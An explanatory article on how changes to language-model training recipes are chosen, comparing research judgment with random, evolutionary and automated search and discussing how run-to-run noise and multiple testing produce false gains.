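# Research taste versus exhaustive experimentation in choosing changes to AI training recipes

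## Training recipes, ablation tests and research taste

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the network batches of text with pieces hidden, compares the network's guesses with the hidden pieces, and adjusts the parameters to make the next guesses slightly better. Before training starts, people choose the shape of the network (its architecture), the text, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments), the schedule on which the adjustments shrink, and many numerical settings. Together, these choices make up the training recipe.

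Recipes matter because computing power is expensive and a better recipe gets more out of the same amount. They change constantly, mostly in small steps. A researcher changes one thing, trains one model with the change and one without, and keeps the change if the score improves. If the only hard part is running these trials, enough hardware is sufficient for progress, but if the hard part is knowing which changes to try, progress depends on people or machines with good judgment, which researchers call taste.

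### From an idea to a standard part

The basic tool is the ablation, a pair of training runs that differ in one recipe change. Any difference in the results comes from the change or from chance, since two runs of the same recipe rarely get the same score. Researchers usually test an idea first in a short run or on a small model. Ideas that pass are tested in a longer or larger run, and those that pass again go into the recipe for a full-scale model.

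*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the AI company Hugging Face built a language model, and one part is titled "Every big model starts with a small ablation". According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the team changed one variable per ablation and scored the trial models on 1,000-question subsets of standard benchmarks to get results quickly. The final run processed 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) on 384 Nvidia H100 processors, so it was important to catch harmful changes beforehand.

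Noam Shazeer, then a researcher at Google, followed one such change from start to finish in a short paper of 2020. The change concerns the Transformer, the architecture of most current language models. A Transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which work on each position in the text separately. In the usual feed-forward layer the computer multiplies the vector *x* for a position by a matrix, replaces every negative number in the result with zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix:

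FFN(x) = max(xW₁, 0) W₂

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half of this with a gated linear unit, or GLU, a layer that Yann Dauphin and colleagues had introduced in 2016. Here the computer multiplies *x* by two separate matrices, passes one of the results through a squashing function σ, and multiplies the two results together number by number (⊗):

FFN(x) = (σ(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

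The squashed half acts as a gate that controls how much of the other half gets through. Shazeer also tried replacing σ with other functions. Swish gives SwiGLU, GELU gives GEGLU, ReLU gives ReGLU, and leaving the function out gives a "bilinear" layer.

The gated layer has three matrices where the old one has two, so at the same width, part of any difference in score would have come from its larger size. Shazeer therefore cut the gated layer's width from 3,072 to 2,048, which gives the two layers the same number of parameters. He then trained four models of each kind for 65,536 steps, to see how much the score varies between repeats, and one model of each kind for 524,288 steps. Afterwards he trained each long-run model further on a mixture of language-understanding tasks. The loss below measures how badly the model predicts missing text, so lower is better. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding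 tests, where higher is better.

| Feed-forward layer | Loss, short runs | Loss, long run | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the baseline) | 1.997 | 1.677 | 72.76 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 | 72.98 |
| Swish | 1.994 | 1.683 | 72.40 |
| GLU | 1.982 | 1.663 | 73.95 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 | 73.81 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 | 73.96 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 | 74.56 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 | 1.645 | 73.66 |

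All five gated layers beat the baseline at both training lengths. The best, GEGLU, lowered the long-run loss by 2.6%. That gain is small, but it took only a few changed lines of code and left the model's size and amount of computation the same. The GELU row shows why the long run was worth doing. GELU beat the baseline by 0.014 in the short runs, nearly three times the run-to-run variability of about 0.005, but that advantage was gone in the long training run.

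*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) retested many proposed changes a year later. GEGLU again lowered the final loss, from 1.865 to 1.807, and GELU again looked better early but tied at the end. Results were more mixed on the tasks that came after pre-training, where ReGLU improved two of three scores but lowered the third, for question answering, from 24.60 to 21.96. GLU variants still came into wide use, and in May 2024 *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* described SwiGLU as the most widely used variant in recent large language models.

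The loss in the table is a validation score, because it comes from text that Shazeer kept out of training and used to compare the layers. A validation score is reliable for one comparison but becomes less reliable the more often somebody uses it to choose, because the winner among many candidates owes part of its score to luck. A test score avoids this problem by using separate data that plays no part in the choosing. Shazeer's SuperGLUE figures are also validation scores, and he reported the best one from any saved checkpoint of each model, so the SuperGLUE figures in every row are slightly inflated. This does not overturn his ranking, since the baseline had the same advantage, but it would matter much more if he had tried a thousand layers instead of eight.

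### An improvement without an explanation

Shazeer closed his paper by saying he had no explanation for why these layers work. "We attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence," he wrote. People in the field repeat the joke because it describes a familiar experience. The claim behind it is that researchers adopted many lasting changes to training recipes because they scored better, and explained them later or never. The paper is only one example, so it cannot show how often this happens. Published accounts are also a poor basis for an estimate because, as Hugging Face complained, they show what worked and make every decision look obvious in hindsight.

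If the claim is even partly true, it bears on an old argument against rapid progress in AI. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*, an essay answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to surpass humanity by about 2045. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because somebody has to write the software: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software" (quoted in the argument map *Existential risk from AI*). They also argued that understanding gets harder as it accumulates, because each level that scientists master leads to a more complicated one and demands more specialised knowledge. They called this the complexity brake.

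Most of their essay concerns brain science. AI Impacts' step-by-step summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, distinguishes three routes: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. AI companies took the third, so that is the part relevant to training recipes. According to the summary, the brake applies there too, so improving an intelligent system should require an understanding of it that is increasingly hard to gain. AI Impacts also remarked that the essay offers too little support for anyone to judge its claims about the pace of research.

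Cannon (2011) replied almost at once, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that the singularity does not require understanding. His example was brain scanning, which lets people model and simulate systems that they cannot explain. Trial and error is a simpler example. Shazeer could not explain why the gate in his layer helped, but it did, and other developers built it into their models without waiting for a theory.

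The reply depends on two conditions, though. The first is a score worth trusting. Shazeer had to believe that the loss on held-out text tracks a model's quality, and he said he did. That belief is a kind of understanding, but of the measurement rather than the mechanism. The second condition is that the changes somebody tries include good ones. Shazeer tried seven. He could have altered the feed-forward layer in many other ways, and nearly all of them would presumably have done nothing or made the model worse. He picked a gating idea that had already worked in an earlier kind of network and combined it with functions that other researchers already used. His joke is about why the layers work, not how he came to try those seven. A defender of the complexity brake can therefore argue that perhaps nobody needs to understand why a change works, but somebody, or something, still has to choose which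 changes to try.

### What taste covers

Researchers use the word "taste" loosely for skill at choosing which changes to make to a training recipe. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste more carefully, as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It distinguishes taste from implementation, which covers writing code, debugging and running the experiments.

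Research taste can be divided into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste is about which problem to work on, for instance whether to spend the next three months on the feed-forward layer, the training data or the optimizer. Tactical taste is about how to investigate the chosen problem, including which variants to run first, how long the runs should be, how many repeats are enough, what a gain of 0.014 means, and whether the next experiment should follow it up or drop it. Jaffe and Sherburn call this tactical part experimental taste, and their benchmark tests only that. It involves interpreting results as much as choosing runs. For example, a researcher who had stopped after Shazeer's short runs might well have adopted GELU.

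Taste in this sense is different from understanding. It is judged by how often a researcher's experiments succeed, regardless of where the judgment behind them comes from. A researcher may reliably sense that a change will help without being able to explain why, much as Shazeer could not explain his layers after the fact. Someone with an elegant theory may still be poor at predicting which changes will help.

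*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) also found a division between planning and implementation. For this study, published in August 2024 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their working days. The sample is small and comes from an earlier stage of AI, so the answers are best read as history. Six participants stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important to a project, but their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time. Most of the time went to engineering and debugging. One participant guessed that debugging, broadly defined, made up about 70% of the time they spent coding.

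The interviewees also distinguished high-level planning from detailed planning, a split similar to the one between strategic and tactical taste. Some compared it to how senior advisers supply a project and their students work out the experiments. The interviewees thought high-level planning and the analysis of results were hard to automate, but they disagreed about detailed planning because they had different views of how formulaic it is. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation.

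One of them raised a problem that applies to ablations in general. If a researcher asks an agent (a language model that acts in a loop, writing code and running it) to test a method and the agent reports that the method failed, the researcher can't tell from the report alone whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. The same is true of a human assistant. A false negative can lead researchers to abandon a good idea, and deciding which failures deserve a second attempt is again a matter of taste.

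Automated implementation advanced faster than most of the eight expected. Only two of them predicted that within five years agents would carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions. About two years later, Jaffe and Sherburn used such an agent as a routine tool in their benchmark. The person or model under test describes each experiment in words, and a fixed coding model writes and runs it. Their experiments fit on a single processor, so this falls short of running a cluster of hundreds. Still, it has made choosing experiments much easier to study separately from implementing them.

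### Between blind search and perfect foresight

Research taste can be pictured as a scale with a hypothetical researcher at each end. At one end, a researcher with no judgment tries changes at random and keeps whatever scores better, which is blind search. The researcher at the other end has perfect foresight and runs only experiments that will succeed, so each run confirms what the researcher already knew.

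The difference between them is their hit rate, the share of tested changes that give a real improvement. If every test uses an amount *c* of compute and the hit rate is *p*, finding one improvement takes *c/p* on average. This assumes that the tests are always accurate, which they aren't. At a hit rate of one in fifty, an improvement takes an average of fifty tests, and at one in five it takes five. The second researcher therefore finds ten times as many improvements as the first on the same hardware, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn treat taste as a multiplier on computing power and why forecasts of AI progress include it.

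When tests take a lot of compute, blind search becomes impractical because there are too many combinations to try. Shazeer reported about 0.15 seconds per training step on his cluster, so one long run would take roughly 22 hours and all the runs in his table, short and long, about 11 days. That is a modest amount of time to compare eight layer variants. But ten yes-or-no decisions about a recipe allow 1,024 combinations, and long runs for all of them would have taken the same cluster two and a half years. Testing the decisions one at a time takes far fewer runs but misses changes that help only in combination with others.

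Nobody can perfectly predict which changes will help. Even Shazeer's short list contained two, GELU and Swish, that did not improve the final loss, and researchers usually drop the worst candidates before publishing a list.

So real research happens somewhere in between, and where depends a good deal on how much time and compute a test takes. A researcher whose trial takes three hours can tolerate being wrong most of the time, but one setting the recipe for an 11-trillion-token run can't, and has to rely on judgment and the evidence from small trials. The complexity brake may return here in a weaker form. If good changes become rarer as a recipe improves, *p* falls and each gain takes more compute, unless researchers get better at choosing changes at the same rate or tests come to need less compute. Allen and Greaves's essay gives no way to tell whether better choosing would then require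 the deep understanding they had in mind or only more experience of what tends to work.

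## How far trying changes without judgment can go

One large advantage of blind search over judgment is that a computer can do all of it once somebody has chosen which settings may vary and within what limits. A program trains a model with each of many combinations and selects the combination with the best validation score. Researchers have worked for decades on doing this well, usually under the name hyperparameter optimization. A hyperparameter is any setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network.

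### Grids, random draws and the number 59

The oldest method is grid search, in which the researcher picks a few values for each setting and trains a model for every combination. Two settings with three values each need nine runs, but four settings with four values each need 256, and every further setting multiplies the number of runs by the number of values tried for it.

Grids also waste runs when some settings don't matter. If only one of the two settings in the nine-run grid affects the result, the grid tests just three values of that setting, three times each. Nine randomly drawn combinations would have tested nine different values of it.

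*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared random search with an earlier team's grid searches, which had used about 100 trials each to tune small neural networks on a set of image-classification tasks. Bergstra and Bengio drew combinations of seven settings at random from roughly the same ranges, and eight draws matched or beat the grids. When they also varied how they preprocessed the images, with many options that did harm, they needed 32 draws to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more draws, though, this wider search found better models than the narrow one had.

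A statistical model fitted to the results showed that between one and four of the seven settings mattered on any one data set. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings varied from task to task, so nobody could have designed one good grid in advance.

They also ran a test that comes close to comparing taste with blind search. The earlier team had tuned an early type of deep network with 32 settings by combining grid search with an expert's step-by-step adjustments. Random search did equally well on four of seven data sets and better on one. The expert was ahead on the other two, so experience helped, but not by much.

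The arithmetic behind random search is short. If a share *q* of all combinations is good enough, the chance that *T* random draws all miss it is (1 − *q*)ᵀ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ

If combinations of settings are drawn independently at random, 59 draws give just over a 95% chance of finding at least one of the best 5%. The same chance of finding one of the best 0.1% takes about 2,995 draws. In general, a 95% chance of finding one in the best fraction *q* takes about 3/*q* draws. This number doesn't depend on how many settings there are, so 59 draws are enough for two settings or two hundred.

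With 59 random trials, there is a 95% chance that at least one lands in the best 5% of the search space, but that 5% may not contain anything good, because it is only a ranking within the limits somebody chose. A team with a strong recipe may already beat 99.9% of the combinations in the space, in which case a typical member of the best 5% would be a step backwards. Having the same chance of landing in the best 0.1% takes 2,995 trials. On the cluster where Shazeer compared feed-forward layers, a long run took about 22 hours, so 59 trials run one after another would take 54 days, and 2,995 would take seven and a half years.

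Each separate idea added to a list doubles the number of possible combinations. The ten yes-or-no decisions considered earlier allowed 1,024 combinations. Twenty allow 1,048,576, which would take about 2,600 years to test on Shazeer's cluster. Even testing only the pairs among twenty ideas takes 190 runs. Random sampling avoids testing every combination, but the best 5% would still include more than 52,000 combinations, most of which presumably miss a useful change or include a harmful one.

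At a hit rate of 3%, finding one improvement takes about 33 trials on average. A team that runs exactly 33 trials still has a 37% chance of finding nothing, and it needs 99 to be 95% sure of at least one success. Better judgment helps by raising the hit rate, while blind methods help by reducing the compute each trial needs.

### Stopping bad runs early

Most bad combinations look bad quickly, so a program can give every candidate a short run, throw out the worst and spend the savings on the rest. This is successive halving. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, worked through an example with 81 combinations in which the program keeps the best third at each round:

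| Round | Combinations still running | Passes over the data for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 |

Each round takes 81 passes, so the total is 405. Training all 81 combinations to the end would take 6,561 passes, about sixteen times as many. The same 405 passes would be enough for only five complete runs, and the chance that at least one of five random draws lands in the best 5% of the space is 23%. With 81 draws the chance is 98%, provided the early rounds don't eliminate the good ones.

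Some recipes start slowly and finish well, and a program that cuts candidates after one pass will discard them. Others, like the GELU layer in Shazeer's table, have an early lead that later disappears. How harshly to cut depends on how soon good and bad candidates separate, which nobody knows in advance. Hyperband, from Li and colleagues, therefore runs several versions of this procedure side by side. One starts with 81 combinations and cuts hard, another starts with 27 and gives each three passes before the first cut, and so on up to a version that trains five combinations in full, which is plain random search. In the paper's example, an intermediate version worked best, and Hyperband came close to it without anyone having to guess which version to use.

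Li and colleagues found Hyperband more than twenty times faster than random search on three image data sets. On one of them, CIFAR-10, the best settings it found reached 17.0% error after a final long training run. The best published result by a human expert with the same architecture and no extra image manipulation was 18%. Search therefore did better than expert judgment, though on an old network with eight settings to tune.

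Hyperband speeds up testing but chooses candidates at random. According to *DEHB* (2021), a paper on a later tuning method, Hyperband can fall behind cleverer methods in long runs because it never uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Li and colleagues also pointed out that Hyperband works better when the random draws already lean towards good combinations. So a person who knows roughly where to look can still help, even when testing is fully automated.

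### Searches for whole architectures

In the late 2010s, researchers went from tuning settings to searching for the shape of the network. Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) made this a popular subject. Zoph and Le used one neural network, the controller, to propose designs for others, trained each design, and rewarded the controller based on the design's validation accuracy. The search went through 12,800 designs for CIFAR-10, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that this took three to four weeks, or roughly 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days. The best design had 3.65% error, about as good as the best human designs of the time.

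Later searches needed far less computation. In *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019), one search took under four hours on a single GPU and produced a network with 2.82% error. That is about a hundred thousand times less GPU time, not counting the final training of the winner. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues attributed much of the field's saving to better search spaces. Researchers now usually searched for one small block rather than a whole network, assembled it from layers that experts had already designed, and repeated it in a fixed layout. Many also shared one set of trained weights among all the candidates, so scoring a new design took almost no extra training.

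There was some evidence that the search methods deserved credit for the results. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), the best network from a reinforcement-learning search beat the best one from random search by more than one percentage point on CIFAR-10, with the same number of designs tried. But in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar noted that other papers had tried only a few random designs, some just one and others 8 or 24. They gave random search the same computing budget as a leading method called DARTS and added early stopping, which let them try over 300 designs on the Penn Treebank, a small language-modelling test. The table shows some of their results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

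| Where the network came from | Search cost | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's search | 10,000 CPU-days | 64.0 |
| Random search in an earlier paper, 8 designs | 2 GPU-days | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 2 GPU-days | 56.4 |
| DARTS | 2 GPU-days | 55.7 |
| Random search with shared weights | 1.25 GPU-days | 55.5 |
| A hand-designed network with a richer output layer | none | 54.4 |

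Random search with shared weights beat every automated method in the comparison. Its lead is fragile, since a repeat with different random seeds gave 56.5, but it clearly performed about as well as far more complicated methods. The hand-designed network beat them all, although its output layer would probably have improved the searched networks too.

Random search did so well because people had already filled the search space with good designs. If nearly every combination of the permitted parts makes a decent network, it hardly matters how a program chooses among them. Most of the judgment went into picking the parts before the search began.

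### Starting from nothing, and starting from AdamW

Real and colleagues tested what happens when people hold back that help. Their search space contained 65 mathematical operations of about high-school level, with no neural-network layers and no built-in learning method. Each candidate was a short program that had to set itself up, make predictions and learn from its errors.

AutoML-Zero measured how rare good programs are by drawing programs at random and counting how many beat a hand-designed one. For linear regression, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, one in ten million did. For harder tasks, as few as one in a trillion did. These rates were measured after restricting the operations and fixing the program length to make the search easier. By the 3/*q* rule, a 95% chance of finding at least one such program would take thirty million draws at the first rate and three trillion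 at the second.

So they used evolutionary search, which goes as follows:

1. Start with a population of programs, here all empty.
2. Pick a few at random and take the one with the best score.
3. Copy it and change the copy at random, by adding or removing an instruction, altering one argument, or rewriting a whole section.
4. Add the copy to the population, remove the oldest member, and repeat.

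The changes are still made without judgment, but each new program begins as a copy of one that works relatively well. On the straight-line task, this was five times as efficient as random search. The gap grew as tasks got harder, until random search found nothing. Real and colleagues' explanation is that a half-finished learning method already scores a little better than an empty program, so the search can keep it and build on it, whereas random search would have to generate the finished method all at once.

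AutoML-Zero started from empty programs and arrived at small neural networks that learn by backpropagation, the standard way of turning errors into adjustments to a network's weights. Its best program reached 84.1% on a simplified image task, against 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned just as thoroughly. That program also multiplied two versions of its input together, much as Shazeer's gated layers do. People had already invented nearly everything useful in it, and the search could not find some standard techniques, such as convolution, because its operations did not allow them.

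Above all, the trials were tiny. A single processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, and the main experiment used 10,000 processes. Nobody can test changes to a large language model anywhere near that fast.

Later projects at Google therefore started from a good human design. In 2021 David So and colleagues evolved variants of the Transformer and arrived at Primer, whose gains came mostly from two small changes. One squares the output of the ReLU function, and the other adds a small convolution inside the attention layers to blend each position with its neighbours. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar search for optimizers in enough detail to show where people intervened.

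The researchers first tried random search on a cheap task. More than two million random programs produced nothing close to AdamW, the hand-designed optimizer that most large models used. Applied in reverse, the 3/*q* rule implies that fewer than about 1.5 in a million such programs are as good as AdamW. So they started the evolutionary search with a population of only AdamW copies. Each trial took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips, and each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The computer skipped about nine in ten of them because they were equivalent to programs it had already scored. Including repeats, the project used about 3,000 chip-days. Random search and tuning only AdamW's constants both did clearly worse than the evolutionary search, even with four times the compute.

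The winners were still a long way from usable. The real training jobs were more than ten thousand times larger than the trial tasks, and many programs that kept improving on the small tasks got worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues passed the candidates through a series of bigger tests, then removed instructions that made little difference and rewrote the rest by hand. What remained was Lion. AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, while Lion keeps only one, *m*, a running average of past gradients (the directions of adjustment that the errors suggest). At each step it blends *m* with the current gradient *g* and uses only the sign of the result:

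update = sign(0.9 *m* + 0.1 *g*)

Every parameter therefore moves by the same amount, up or down, apart from a standard term that shrinks large weights.

Lion improved image models, raising accuracy by up to two percentage points and matching earlier results with as little as a fifth of the computing in the initial training. The evidence is weaker for large language models. Chen and colleagues trained three, with up to 7.5 billion parameters, and found that Lion's loss did not differ from that of Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer, although the models trained with Lion had slightly higher average scores on later tasks. They also reported that Lion's advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant on some large language data sets.

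People had supplied the Lion search's starting program, its list of 45 permitted functions, the trial tasks, the sequence of larger tests and the final clean-up. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) still left this kind of search out of its experiments as too inefficient, citing the 30,000 evaluations that a single Lion search needed even with a head start. Those evaluations took only about 300 chip-days in total because each was small. At Shazeer's 22 hours each, 30,000 evaluations run one after another would take 75 years.

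AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to suggest changes instead of making them at random. A program gives the model some of the best code so far, the model suggests an edit, and an automatic test scores the result to determine whether it joins the pool. Selection works much as it did for Lion, but the search is no longer blind, because the model has learned from a great deal of human code and mathematics. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23% faster and shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1%. Speed is unusually easy to test, because a test takes little time and gives a clear answer. Most recipe changes take longer to test and give less clear results, and agents that edit the training code itself, such as Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, have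 to deal with that.

### Does the space of recipes have any structure?

The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay, offers a way to think about when judgment pays. Picture every possible choice as a place on a map, with its quality as the height of the ground, and suppose that the only way to learn the height is to go there. He distinguishes three kinds of landscape:

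- **Random.** Each height is independent of all the others. Trying one place gives no information about any other, so intelligence is worthless beyond remembering where one has been. His examples include discovering new viruses.
- **Rugged.** Nearby places have similar heights, but distant places have nothing to do with each other. The best guess about a new spot depends only on its neighbours, and a simple rule can make that guess.
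- **Regular.** Some deeper pattern connects the whole map, so that observations in one region improve predictions about another. Here better reasoning leads to better choices. Protein folding is his main example.

On a random landscape, where each trial is an independent draw, progress depends only on the number of trials and the distribution of quality. If quality has a maximum, progress eventually stops. If the distribution has a thin tail, the best quality found grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, so going from 100 trials to 10,000 only doubles the gain. If the tail is thick, it grows as a power of the number of trials, and more computing keeps helping. New records also quickly become rare. Each of *n* trials is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/*n*, or one in a hundred at the hundredth trial.

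Recipe space does not look random. If it were, a copy of a good program with one change would be no better than a fresh draw, and evolution could not beat random search. AutoML-Zero and Lion both show that evolution does much better than random search. This only establishes that similar recipes tend to perform similarly, which makes the landscape rugged. On a rugged landscape, a simple rule such as "copy the best and change something" already captures much of the available gain, so evolution's success is evidence that recipe space has structure but only weak evidence that taste matters.

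Taste can help only if patterns carry over between distant parts of the search space. Shazeer's results suggest that some do. All five of his gated layers beat the baseline in the long runs, while neither of the ungated alternatives did. If each variant had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, all five would succeed only once in 100,000 tries. Something about gating itself helps, and gating came from a different kind of network, so a researcher who had seen it work there had good reason to try it in a Transformer. Cunningham also lists optimizing algorithms among the regular landscapes, but only in his endnotes and without evidence.

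Some evidence favors trying changes without judgment. Bergstra and Bengio found that the settings that mattered changed from one data set to the next, so experience with one task was only partly useful on another. In the narrow spaces used for architecture search, random sampling did about as well as any other method.

How far trying changes without judgment can go probably depends on how much of the space of possible changes one looks at.

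Good recipes are so rare among all possible programs that random search is hopeless, and nearly all the progress comes from knowing where to start. Once experts have narrowed the search to a region where most choices are decent and the differences are small, random search can make the remaining choices. The experts' contribution is then easy to overlook because they made it before the search began.

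Cunningham also argues that AI can be useful even where testing is expensive, such as in the initial training runs of large models. He disagrees with Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis of Google, who by his account expect AI to be useful only where evaluation is cheap. He reasons that a researcher with any information about the candidates should test the most promising ones first and stop when the next test is no longer worth its cost.

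Suppose a team has 1,000 ideas, of which 30 would work, and someone can rank them just well enough to put half of the good ones in the top 100. Of those 100 ideas, 85 would still fail, but testing only them raises the hit rate from 3% to 15%. The team then needs about seven trials on average to find an improvement, instead of 33.

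## Why a gain in a cheap test can vanish in repeat runs or at larger scale

The hit-rate arithmetic assumed accurate tests, in which every good change raises the score and every useless one leaves it alone. Real tests are less reliable because scores depend partly on luck, and a result that is correct for a small model can be wrong for the large one the team wants to build. Both problems hurt blind search more than they hurt a researcher with good judgment, because blind search tests more changes and a smaller share of them are good.

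### How much a score moves when nothing changes

Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the text in a random order. A random number generator determines both, starting from a number called the seed. Changing only the seed gives a slightly different model with a slightly different score.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much results vary by chance on five tasks that used fairly small networks, from classifying photographs to predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of chance, the researchers trained a network 200 times, varying that source and fixing the rest. The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variation, while starting values and data order each caused less, in about equal amounts. The overall spread was about as large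 as the usual gap between one published record and the next, so some of those records were probably due to luck.

They then simulated researchers choosing between two methods with this amount of noise. A researcher who ran each method once and required a gain as large as a typical published one accepted a worthless method about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real improvements. Repeating the runs with only the starting values changed helped little, because all the runs shared one round of tuning and one split of the data. Even on the task where this helped most, any number of such repeats gave about as much information as two fully independent runs.

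Studies of language models report very different amounts of variation between repeat runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.008 in validation loss (the standard deviation is the typical distance between one run and the average). Varying only the starting values or only the data order gave nearly the same figure. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) gives much smaller figures, between 0.0002 and 0.003 depending on the settings, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three separately drawn sets of text. *Straight to Zero* (2025) also found very little variation in a 111-million-parameter model, except at the highest learning rates, where training sometimes became unstable. The largest of these figures is about forty times the smallest, so a team has to measure the variation in its own runs.

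Benchmark scores are noisier than loss because a benchmark may have only a thousand questions, while loss averages over millions or billions of predicted words. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the data order stayed the same and only the starting values changed. Larger effects can still stand out. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), researchers trained a model on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the baseline's average ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, while the gain was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a single grammar benchmark, though, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a team that ran only one seed could have reported either a loss or a gain.

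The error bars that researchers usually report cover only the variation from the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large. The team had been comparing recipes as though repeat runs would give the same score, and concluded that it had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to detect.

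### Sixteen winners among 700 useless changes

Suppose a team tests 700 changes that do nothing at all. It knows the baseline's average score precisely from many runs, trains each changed recipe once, and accepts any change that beats the baseline by two standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a useless change passes with a probability of about 2.3%. The team therefore accepts

700 × 0.0228 ≈ 16

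changes, none of which does anything.

If the baseline is trained only once, the expected number of false wins rises to 55, and the actual number depends heavily on that run. About one useless change passes if the run came out one standard deviation better than average, and about 111 pass if it came out one standard deviation worse.

On average, the 16 winners appear 2.4 standard deviations better than the baseline, though their true gain is zero. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. It inflates real gains too. Suppose the team also tests 20 changes that each help by one standard deviation. Only about three pass, with an average measured gain of 2.5 standard deviations, two and a half times the true gain. The team has now accepted 19 changes, of which three are real improvements, and it can hardly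 tell from the scores which three.

Many automatic searches can get stuck this way because they compare each new candidate with the best score so far, which may be a lucky one. If a useless change has set the record at 2.4 standard deviations above the true average, the next change needs 4.4 to pass, and one with a real gain of one standard deviation gets there about once in 2,700 tries. The search would seem to have run out of improvements, but running the current best recipe a second time would fix this.

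Repeating runs with new seeds removes only part of the luck, because a change may also happen to suit the particular questions in the validation set, and that advantage recurs in every run. If 700 equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 50%, answered the same 1,000 questions and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 55%. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice. It grows slowly with the number of candidates (with 7,000 models, the best would score about 56%) and shrinks as the validation set gets larger. A separate test set can reveal the effect, but only until the team starts checking it after every experiment.

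### Paying for repeat runs

A stricter bar would remove the false wins, but it would also reject nearly all small real gains. The Bonferroni correction, a standard method, divides the error rate a researcher will tolerate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false win among 700 tests below 5%, it sets the bar at 3.8 standard deviations. A real gain of one standard deviation would then pass only about once in 400 tries.

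Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise. The average of *k* runs has a standard deviation √*k* times smaller than that of a single run, so nine runs cut the noise to a third and 36 cut it to a sixth. Most recipe gains are small, so detecting them can take many runs.

Sequential testing saves some compute by testing every change a little and repeating only the tests of those that still look promising. It resembles successive halving, except that the survivors get more repeats instead of longer runs. The table compares four ways of testing the 700 useless changes and the 20 that help by one standard deviation. The three-round version first drops any change that scores below the baseline. It then gives the rest three new runs, keeps those whose average gain is at least half a standard deviation, and gives these nine more. All four methods assume a precisely measured baseline, and the final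 threshold is always two standard deviations of the average the team uses.

| Way of testing 720 changes | Training runs | Useless changes accepted | Real gains found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each | 720 | 16 | 3 |
| One run each, then nine more for the winners | about 890 | fewer than 1 | 3 |
| Three rounds | about 2,550 | 1 or 2 | 11 |
| Nine runs each | 6,480 | 16 | 17 |

Testing every change with nine runs finds the most real gains, but it accepts as many useless changes as testing with a single run, because the error rate per change is the same. The three rounds use about 40% of the compute, find two-thirds as many real gains, and accept almost no useless changes. Using new runs in each round is important because a team that keeps adding runs to one average, and stops as soon as the average clears the bar, gives each useless change several chances to pass by luck. Proper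 sequential tests compensate by setting a higher bar for early checks.

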